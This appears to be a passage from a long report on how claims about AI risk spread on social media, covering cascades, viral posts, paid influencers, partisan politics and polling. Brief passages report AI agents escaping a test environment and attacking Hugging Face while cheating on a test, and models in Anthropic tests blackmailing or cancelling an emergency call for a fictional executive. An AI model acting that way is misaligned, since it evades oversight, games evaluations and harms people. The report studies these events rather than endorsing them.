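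Few researchers have counted claims about AI risk on Reddit, YouTube, TikTok or X. Most existing content analyses cover how people use AI and feel about it. Miyazaki and colleagues studied about three million tweets on generative AI up to early 2023 and found a generally positive mood, except among illustrators. Haensch and colleagues found that many of 100 popular TikTok videos about ChatGPT promoted it for writing essays or code. Neither study measured how much of what people see about the dangers of AI is false, or whether exaggeration is more common than denial, so anyone who says social media is full of one or the other is relying on impressions.

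### How a community can agree on something false

Claims spread easily in groups whose members all know one another, because each member hears them from several friends. Centola (2010) tested this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* by inviting people to join a health forum and controlling who could see whose decisions. In networks where a person's contacts were also connected to one another, 54% joined, compared with 38% in networks with random connections. The experiment measured joining a forum rather than accepting a claim, but both may depend on seeing several other people go first.

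An information cascade occurs when people follow the visible choices of those before them and ignore their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that sensible people can produce one. Suppose members of a forum decide, one after another, whether a report about an AI system is true. Each member has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and can see the earlier decisions, but not the evidence behind them. If the evidence on both sides is equal, a member follows their own evidence.

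The first member follows their own evidence, and so does the second. What happens next depends on whether they agree.

| The first two members | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | Everyone after them gives the right answer |
| Both are wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | Everyone after them gives the wrong answer |
| One is right and one is wrong | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 | Their decisions cancel out, and the next two members start again |

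If the first two members agree, the third has two decisions on one side and at most one piece of evidence on the other, so it is reasonable to follow the first two. The fourth member knows this and therefore learns nothing from the third member's decision, which leaves the fourth and everyone later in the same position as the third.

Since a split only restarts the process, the probability that the group ends up wrong is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, whether the forum has a hundred members or a million. But if 101 members had voted in secret, the majority would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Together the members have enough evidence to find the answer, but after the first few decisions nobody reveals any more of it.

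Real groups are less rigid than this. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran long sequences of such decisions in a laboratory (*Self-correcting information cascades*, 2007) and found that people often trusted their own evidence more than the model predicts. This broke many cascades and allowed groups to recover from wrong ones. Cascades are also fragile in theory. A thousand matching opinions may rest on only two people's evidence, so one good piece of new public evidence can reverse them.

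The model applies most directly to communities in which a few people speak early and the rest can see what they think. LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, displays a score for each post and gives more weight to votes from users with a high reputation. Scores like these can influence later votes. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen new comments on a news website a single positive vote. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote such a comment, and final scores were 25% higher on average. LessWrong lets users vote separately on whether they agree with a comment and whether it is worth reading, which may help, but they can see both scores before voting.

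The investor Marc Andreessen is a leader among people who want faster AI development. His *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) listed "existential risk" among the ideas of a campaign against technology. A follower who sees the whole subject that way may dismiss a documented incident without looking at the evidence. Skeptics of AI can use the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a similar way. It comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues and describes a system that strings words together without understanding them. Someone who uses it to dismiss a test of a 2026 model is relying on a judgment about much older systems.

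Agreement in all three communities might come from deference, or from many people examining the same evidence and reaching the same conclusion. Nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes. Where two leaders took their views from the same source, even the model's 84% accuracy is too high, because the group has only one piece of evidence and is right 70% of the time.

### "Something Big Is Happening"

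On February 10, 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells an AI writing assistant, posted a 5,000-word essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening." It compared the moment to February 2020, just before most people understood what COVID would do, and predicted that AI would soon do to other jobs what it had already done to Shumer's. The essay had more than 20 million views within 24 hours and 65 million after two days, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. *#256*, an issue of Haley Nahman's newsletter, later put the figure at 80 million.

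Fortune printed a shortened version of Shumer's essay *Something big is happening in AI* (2026) the next morning. It addressed family and friends outside the AI industry and ended by asking readers to share it with someone they cared about. Sharing it could therefore feel like a kindness, even to someone unsure whether the essay was right.

Not all of those views represent readers, because X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and one person can produce several. *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) described X's counts as not always reliable, and also misnamed the essay "Something Big Is Coming." The blog post *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026) guaranteed that very few people had read the whole essay, which was a guess, but a plausible one given how many people share links they haven't opened.

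Some of the essay was based on documents. Its longer version quoted OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published five days earlier, which described a programming model as "instrumental in creating itself." Some headlines had already turned this into "Codex built itself," which Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called an overstatement. OpenAI had described the model helping with tasks such as debugging, managing deployments and handling test results. This sped up the model's development, but people were still directing it.

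The longer version also cited METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every few months. The trend was real, but the longer version left out that METR's measure refers to tasks that a model completes only half the time. That failure rate would matter to an employer deciding whether to replace a worker.

Elsewhere in the essay, Shumer overstated the certainty of a forecast. Shumer wrote that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted that AI "will eliminate" half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but Amodei had told Axios in May 2025 only that it could. At least one claim in the essay was false. Shumer wrote that free versions of AI tools were more than a year behind the paid ones, using ChatGPT as the example, but OpenAI had given free users GPT-5 only six months earlier, in August 2025.

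The rest was testimony and opinion. Readers could not check Shumer's account of leaving an AI to program for four hours and finding the work done perfectly. The warning that no work done on a computer was safe "in the medium term" remains unresolved, and because it had no date, it is hard to see what would refute it.

Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, accepted that AI could complete complex tasks at record speed but called the essay's tone and conclusions irresponsible. Fortune published their reply on February 20, nine days after it had printed the essay. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* collected other reactions, many of which dismissed the essay as an advertisement. The columnist Megan McArdle argued that the essay's success supported its thesis, because AI must be very disruptive if text that critics called AI-generated could persuade so many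 people. The essay's success is some evidence that AI can help write persuasive prose, but not that it can do a lawyer's job. McArdle's argument also assumes that the people who saw the essay believed it.

Nahman's account shows how a reader can react before checking the source. Her chest tightened as she read the essay in bed, and she learned only afterwards that Shumer had a record of exaggerating his own models' performance.

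### The week after Jacob Coxon resigned

On the evening of September 8, 2026, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In seven posts he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. The first post had more than 115 million views by the next evening, according to *Scoop*, Mills's (2026) interview with Coxon for Axios. By September 13 it had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

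Similar warnings had reached far fewer people than Coxon's. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gave 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Leike was much more senior than Coxon.

#### What was true in the coverage

| Claim | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People who build AI believe it could kill everyone | Documented for some of them | Senior Anthropic researchers agreed publicly, under their own names |
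| The chance of this within ten years is above 10% | Opinion | It is the personal estimate of one of those researchers |
| Anthropic and OpenAI are not acting responsibly | Opinion | Coxon published no documents or specific examples |
| Coxon spent three years at Anthropic | False | He told Mills that he had been there for four months |
| The posts reached 100 million people | Unsupported | X had counted views |

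The estimate above 10% came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Fortune (2026) quoted Hubinger as saying "within the next decade," or by about 2036. The summary of paddo's article changed this to "this decade," which ends about six years sooner. Coxon's post had said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade," so the change made Hubinger appear to confirm Coxon's date as well as the danger.

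The false claim about three years came from a headline. Coxon had written that he spent three years doing research at both companies, and the Associated Press repeated this correctly in Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), but the headline described a researcher alarmed by "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab." The same article said the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Other accounts of Coxon's time at Anthropic conflict. Paddo's article says he joined in July, which would make his time there about two months, but also gives a figure of four months.

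Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was concerned that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. That argument is reasonable, but it is a prediction, and many readers of the posts probably took it for a report of something he had witnessed. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that he had shared no emails, screenshots or specific examples. The complaint is fair for his charge of irresponsibility, but it is weak against his claim about what AI developers believe, because several of them confirmed it.

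#### Why this warning spread and others did not

Some of the press coverage was arranged before Coxon's post became popular. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's thread appeared, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Paddo considered this an ordinary press embargo. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, called it media manipulation by an organized ideological group, though he thought Coxon's fears were sincere. On September 24, Pirate Wires reported in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with outside organizations. Nobody has confirmed this publicly. If it is true, Coxon's denial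 was false, but Hubinger's agreement would be no weaker as evidence.

Coverage then led to more coverage. Pearl (2026) noted in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* that Wikipedia had an article on Coxon by September 9. Wikipedia's rules require a subject to have received significant attention from independent sources. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, appeared the same day. A reader who found the newspaper story, the encyclopedia article and the database entry might count three sources, but they all described the same posts and the replies to them.

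In paddo's view, the posts spread because Anthropic's own staff confirmed them. Hubinger's reply could have had this effect, since Fortune reported it on September 9. Amodei's remark to CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree" cannot explain the spread, because he made it on September 13, when the post already had most of its views.

Lichtenberg offered a different explanation, that public opinion had turned against the AI industry. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% of respondents said that building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. This shift in opinion may have helped, but it does not explain why Sharma's warning reached so few people. Sharma resigned in February 2026, the same month Shumer's essay drew 80 million views, so a large audience for alarming posts about AI already existed.

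Readers' enthusiasm doesn't explain the difference either. Sharma's post received about 5,000 reposts from 1 million views, or one for every 200. Coxon's received about one for every 1,000. A post usually attracts fewer reposts per view as it travels beyond people who already care about the subject, so the lower rate doesn't show that Coxon's post was less persuasive. It does suggest that much of the post's audience came from X's ranking and the news coverage.

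Luck probably mattered too. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let more than 14,000 people download unknown songs. They split some participants into eight groups and showed each person how often others in the same group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded, but most could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. The events of September 2026 happened only once, so nobody can tell how Coxon's posts would have done if the first few hours had gone differently.

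Lichtenberg also suggested an "availability cascade," a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. This can happen to both true and false claims, so Coxon's huge audience is not evidence that he was more credible than Leike or Sharma.

According to paddo, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies from Anthropic's staff a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief they already held once others have done so. Each new statement can then add evidence that was previously hidden, whereas in an information cascade people stop revealing what they know, so each new statement adds almost nothing. Hubinger had worked on the problem for years and did not need Coxon's post to form a view. Most people who reposted it had no such knowledge, so their reposts added very little evidence.

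### Whether exposure changes belief

A view count doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The best experimental evidence on whether claims about AI risk change people's minds is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi. In three experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasized its benefits, then asked participants how concerned they were about various risks.

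Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe, but concern about immediate harms such as bias did not fall and remained much greater in every group. This is strong evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems, at least over the few minutes an experiment lasts. However, participants read headlines that the researchers had chosen, and read them only once. The experiments cannot show whether the effect lasts, or what happens to someone who sees such headlines every day and argues about them with friends.

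They also did not test whether people believe false claims. A headline about extinction can be accurate or misleading, and greater concern could make a reader's views more or less consistent with the evidence.

Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 American adults for *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation in the 2024 U.S. presidential election*, in the *Harvard Misinformation Review*. Four in five were worried about the role of AI in election misinformation. People who followed the news more, particularly on television, tended to worry more, while experience with tools such as ChatGPT made no clear difference. The news may have caused the worry, but worried people may also watch more news. The survey covered only election misinformation, which is a fairly modest danger compared with extinction.

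YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This suggests that repeated exposure to warnings does not determine belief on its own. The two groups may have seen different claims, or heard the same claims from people they trusted to different degrees.

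## Commercial and political interests behind the claims

In 2018 Seth Baum also wrote *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, a companion to his paper on countering misinformation about superintelligence, about people who have something to gain from doubt. He distinguished intellectual skeptics, who want to understand a subject better, from politicized skeptics, who want something else, such as less regulation, though the same statement can serve both purposes.

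Baum's main precedent was the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, cigarette companies responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer by arguing that the science was unsettled and that governments should therefore not act yet. Fossil fuel companies later used this strategy on acid rain and global warming. ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed the science of climate change while the company publicly cast doubt on it.

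Baum thought the strategy could work even better for AI. Doctors outside the tobacco industry studied the harm from cigarettes, but many of the leading experts on AI work for the companies that build it. Nobody can test a superintelligent system before one exists, so doubt is easy to sustain. Companies such as Google and Facebook also control much of what the public sees.

In 2018 this was mostly a forecast. Skeptics were not running advertising campaigns, and only two of the 45 AGI projects Baum had counted dismissed concerns about risk. Baum also foresaw the reverse strategy, in which companies express concern about AI to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise concern for nature.

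The comparison with tobacco is limited because the evidence about smoking became overwhelming, whereas experts still disagree about superintelligence. Someone who doubts the danger may be sincere and may be right. Showing that doubt is politicized requires evidence of motive, such as the internal documents that eventually exposed the tobacco companies.

### What each group gains

Almost everyone who speaks publicly about AI danger could benefit from exaggerating it, from minimizing it, or from both.

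| Group | Possible gain from playing danger up | Possible gain from playing danger down |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Their products seem powerful, and new rules may burden rivals | Fewer rules and lawsuits |
| Investors | Higher prices for companies that sell protection against AI | Continued spending on chips and data centers |
| Safety campaigns and their funders | Donations, recruits and influence over laws | Good relations with AI companies |
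| Critics of the industry | A stronger case for regulation | More attention to harms they consider more urgent |
| Politicians | Support from voters who distrust AI companies | Credit for economic growth, and industry donations |
| Journalists and online creators | Larger audiences | Readers who are tired of alarm |

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn are among the most influential donors to AI safety groups, and both were early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). They could therefore profit from a law that hurt Anthropic's competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the newspaper he worried instead that safety advocates may be too friendly with AI companies to propose anything that would hurt them.

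Critics of the industry also need an audience. In September 2026, several Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill billions of people. The next day, Newport told readers in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI were unable to create superintelligent AI, which presents one side of an unresolved dispute as fact. Nothing suggests that Newport was insincere, but a writer who takes a firm position while a story is in the news is likely to attract more readers than one who calls the question open.

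### The argument that warnings are advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism by people who accept a company's inflated claims and only recast the promised benefits as dangers. His main targets were academics and journalists. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a later essay in which Vinsel complained that progressive scholars study the newest hyped technology instead of technologies that already do harm.

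Other writers now apply the term "criti-hype" to the companies themselves. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) defines it as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. Jones lists executives' failed predictions, such as Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would disappear within two years. Most of these were promises of benefits, so they show that executives forecast badly but not that their warnings are marketing. Jones also writes that none of the dangers the industry warned about, including loss of control, has come to pass. By then, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Jones still calls the existential threat "very real" and objects mainly to the hyperbole.

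Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, a commentary in Fortune, that warnings about AI risk help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. OpenAI and Anthropic hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, so they need investors to believe that their technology is extraordinarily powerful. Serazio reasons that if AI could end civilization, it could also handle routine work such as email. He accepts that the risks may be real.

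#### Testing the argument

Most leaders of the companies that profit most from AI have played down its dangers, though they would have reason to repeat extinction warnings if those warnings sold AI. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that in September 2026, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei was asking for slower development, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia advised people to "run as fast as you can." The argument that extinction warnings are marketing therefore explains, at most, the behavior of the few companies whose leaders give them.

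Serazio also studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. In some, AI organizes a book club or writes a child's fan letter. In paid advertising, companies apparently prefer to make AI look helpful and familiar.

The argument that AI companies' warnings serve as advertising is stronger for some warnings than for others. A company that warns that its model can break into almost any computer system is also describing a skill that customers might pay for. The argument is much weaker when a company admits that its agents attacked another business while trying to cheat on a test, because the company is describing a defect.

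Companies that warned of AI risk only for publicity would probably resist binding rules. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it joined Google and Meta in opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for very expensive models. Its president, Greg Brockman, also funds a political group that opposes strict regulation. Anthropic's record fits the publicity explanation less well. It asked for changes to SB 1047, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It has since given $40 million to a group that campaigns for safety rules.

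Skeptics reply that a large company may want rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. Economists call this regulatory capture. It doesn't explain SB 1047. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the large companies it would have burdened opposed it. This motive is harder to rule out for Anthropic, which already employs many safety researchers and could comply more cheaply than most companies. The text of a proposed rule, including who must obey it and at what cost, is better evidence on this question than a company's stated reasons.

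People with no AI products to sell have given the same warnings. In 1965, before there was an AI industry, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to remain under control. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him his shares. OpenAI later let former employees keep theirs. These people can have other interests, such as fame or donations. Yoshua Bengio, for example, who has spent his career mainly at universities, founded a nonprofit in 2025 that raises money for AI safety research. But none of them gains from making OpenAI's or Anthropic's products look powerful.

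The timing of executives' warnings is mixed evidence for the claim that they serve as advertising. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023, with a successful product to sell, he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. If the warnings were advertising, one would expect the reverse. Elon Musk's behavior fits the claim better. In March 2023, he both signed an open letter calling for a pause on the most powerful AI systems and incorporated his own AI company.

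If Amodei's call for a slowdown, which Altman and Musk supported, was meant as an advertisement to investors, it failed on the first trading day afterward. Nvidia closed down 3.3% that day, September 14, 2026, and its competitor AMD closed down 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10% in Tokyo, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's.

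However, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, Roytburg (2026) explained that investors were separating companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. A slowdown could therefore benefit some developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, and the warnings about extinction had come out six days earlier. The fall mostly reflected investors' views of a slowdown, which may differ from their views of the danger.

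The argument that companies invented the danger to sell products fails these checks. It is very plausible that some companies benefit from some warnings, but that has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. Companies that make smoke alarms profit from warnings about fire, for example, and fire is still a real danger. When a source has an interest in a claim, readers have a reason to look for evidence from someone else.

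### Paid messages on both sides

The skeptics' advertising campaigns that Baum could not find in 2018 now exist, and so do campaigns for the opposite view.

| Who pays | Known money | What it buys | What the public can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million from Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Election ads | Donors and spending |
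| Public First Action | $40 million from Anthropic | Election ads | Anthropic's gift, but not necessarily other donors |
| Future of Life Institute | A planned $100,000 a month | Online content about AI safety | The plan and the number of projects |
| ControlAI | Unknown | Online videos about extinction risk | The sponsor's name, at least for some videos |
| Clients of Urban Legend | Unknown | Posts on X that mostly favor the AI industry | Usually nothing |

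#### Election advertising

The largest known sums went to the US midterm elections of November 2026. For the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. One super PAC, Leading the Future, opposes rules that it thinks constrain innovation. It had spent about $52 million, including $20 million each on a group that courts Democrats and one that courts Republicans.

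Public First Action, which wants safety rules, passes money to super PACs in much the same way. It gave $15.4 million to one supporting Democratic candidates and $7.9 million to one supporting Republicans. Its side asks AI companies to be more open, but the group does not have to name its donors because it is legally a social welfare organization. Anthropic announced its gift, but nobody outside the group can confirm how much others gave.

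These ads rarely contain anything about AI. One ad funded by Leading the Future praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA," while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior." The groups funded by Public First Action also ran ads for and against President Trump, depending on the audience. Ads that never mention AI cannot misinform people about its risks, though the spending can still influence who writes the laws on AI.

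#### Payments to online creators

Funding for online creators may affect what people believe about AI. The Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, had funded 30 projects since starting a digital media program the year before. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their content in that time to be about AI's effects on society, including job losses and catastrophe.

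ControlAI, a British group that warns that AI could cause human extinction, said it pays other people to make videos because theirs reach far more viewers. All the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration received 1.6 million. Creators do not always share their sponsor's opinion. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of the popular channel SciShow, whose host, Hank Green, told a newspaper that he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

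Some of these partnerships are public. The post that introduced the animated video *What if AI just keeps getting smarter* named ControlAI as a partner, credited its founder as a co-writer and acknowledged the group's extensive feedback on the script. Viewers who read the post can allow for ControlAI's involvement when deciding how far to trust the video.

Creators also have a reason to exaggerate even without a sponsor. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, said that a video on Anthropic's blackmail test failed at first. It reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder." The new title was sensational but had some basis, because in another Anthropic test many models cancelled an emergency call that would have saved a fictional executive. Nobody died, though, and that scenario was even more artificial than the blackmail one.

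The evidence about payments on the industry's side is less direct. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, concluded that companies or political groups had probably paid more than 80 people on X to promote articles that mostly favored the AI industry. Some of the articles defended selling chips to China, and others attacked "AI doomers." Of at least two dozen AI campaigns, only three promoted an article that urged caution about AI. Most posts did not mention a sponsor, but one was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

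Model Republic found the campaigns by following links. The links sent readers briefly through a tracking address before the promoted article, and some of the final addresses contained the name of Urban Legend, a marketing company. In an old version of its terms, the company promised creators a fee for actions such as clicks. This is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but it doesn't show that everyone who posted was paid, or identify most of the clients. Some of the posts served Nvidia's interests, but people can promote a company's interests without being paid by it. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic is tied to the Midas Project, a critic of the AI industry.

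This kind of secrecy is common in online politics. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) describes a complex and opaque industry whose posts can look like ordinary citizens' opinions. California investigated influencers' posts that did not disclose payment from a candidate for governor, but closed the case without fines.

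### How the dispute became partisan

In early 2026, opposition to AI companies still crossed party lines. The Inquirer reported that supporters of a shared declaration on AI policy ranged from Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, to the left-wing campaigner Ralph Nader. But the language was already harsh. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the rhetoric of "doomers." An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on superintelligence. Campaigners have reason to take that possible link seriously, although it wouldn't show that the book's forecast is false.

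On September 14, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump published six posts about AI on Truth Social. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said it was a hoax that AI would take over and destroy the world, with robots marching into cities. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reported that he compared this idea with the investigation of his links to Russia and with global warming, which he called a scam. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel."

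Trump's posts made two claims. The first, that AI will not destroy humanity, is a forecast that remains unresolved. The second, that the warnings are a hoax, implies that the people giving them don't believe them. That is false of many of them, including researchers who held the same view for years before it was popular and some who gave up jobs over it. Few of the people giving warnings predict an army of robots.

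Trump also asked why AI companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." This is a fair question, and an awkward one for anyone who thinks profit is the only motive for the warnings.

In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) argued that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the demand for safety as an attempt to deny him his place in history. This is a journalist's interpretation, but Trump had a clear political interest in the boom. He had presented AI as a race with China that America was winning, and the boom had brought new data centers and a rising stock market.

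### Evidence of funding and conspiracy theories

Trump's allies had claimed for some time that the fear of AI was manufactured. In November 2025 his adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by rich donors. As the September 2026 warnings spread, Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop," or psychological operation, connected with the election season and competition from open-source AI.

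Nirit Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported her estimate that these donors had spent more than $1 billion. Moskovitz's organization, then called Open Philanthropy, was by far the largest donor. Weiss-Blatt noted in her Techdirt article that it also helped fund AI Impacts.

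A claim about funding names a payer, a recipient and preferably a sum, and records can show it to be wrong. It becomes a conspiracy theory when someone adds, without evidence, that the recipients are secretly following a common plan. Believers often treat denials as further proof, so nothing could change their minds. Some conspiracy theories turn out to be true. In 2006 an American court found that the tobacco companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking, but the court relied on the companies' own documents.

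Sacks has offered nothing comparable. The $1 billion was for studying and reducing risks as well as publicity, and some of Open Philanthropy's money paid for technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the donors' movement, pointed out that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map share a vocabulary but do not necessarily coordinate. Weiss-Blatt disagrees and calls the movement "top down." She may be right that it would be much smaller without a few rich donors, but that would not make its members insincere or their claims false.

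Sacks also argued that the money had changed public opinion, because 83% of people in a Chinese poll thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this to show what caused the gap. If the donors had created Americans' distrust, Americans should mainly fear what the donors fear. But the public ranked existential risk last among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to relationships, according to the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety and had no obvious reason to want that result.

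An ordinary press embargo, rather than a "psyop," could explain the early publicity for Coxon's resignation. A psyop would also require people who were accusing one another to cooperate, since Coxon's main target was Anthropic, Amodei's company.

Critics on the left popularized a different conspiracy theory, that large technology companies promote fears of extinction to distract people from the harm AI already does. Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance have since advanced versions of it. The theory has the same weakness, because executives at most of the largest companies were publicly playing the danger down.

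### The Politico poll of September 2026

Politico published a poll on September 16 that asked Americans about the danger of AI and the motives of people who warn about it. Public First, a London polling company separate from the similarly named American political group, surveyed 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15. The figures below come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

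| Answer | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | About two-thirds | 70% | 60% |
| Development should pause | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Development should continue | 31% | 28% | 40% |

The "two-thirds" is the 63% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain (17%), a significant risk (20%) or a moderate risk (26%). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The headline of Landymore's article, that most Americans are "terrified," goes beyond these results, because the question was about the size of the risk rather than fear, and only 37% chose an answer stronger than "moderate."

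Most Trump voters disagreed with him about the danger, at least that week. The poll can't show whether his posts changed anyone's mind, since he published them on the second of its three days. The warnings from Coxon and Amodei were also still in the news, so concern may have been unusually high. The parties may still be growing more divided over the danger, since liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in YouGov's 2023 survey.

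About half of those polled thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Distrust of AI was widespread, but only a minority suspected the companies' motives. The two answers can overlap, because an executive can sincerely believe a warning and still know that it helps the company.

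## How people judge whether a source is reliable

Most people cannot check whether an AI system could escape its developers' control, because doing so takes technical training and often evidence that only the developer holds. They can still judge the person making the claim. For example, people who dismiss AI executives' warnings as marketing are judging the executives' motives, which requires no knowledge of AI.

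In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) described the novice/expert problem, in which a novice must decide which experts to trust. By "novice" he meant someone who has no opinion on the subject that they would rely on and cannot become an expert before they have to decide. Some philosophers hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a stronger reason not to. Goldman pointed out that this rule doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, because nobody can believe both.

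### The cues people use

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues argued that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against false information from others. Listeners ask whether a speaker knows the subject and means well, and they compare the claim with what they already believe. These checks usually protect them, but listeners who start with false beliefs tend to distrust people who are right.

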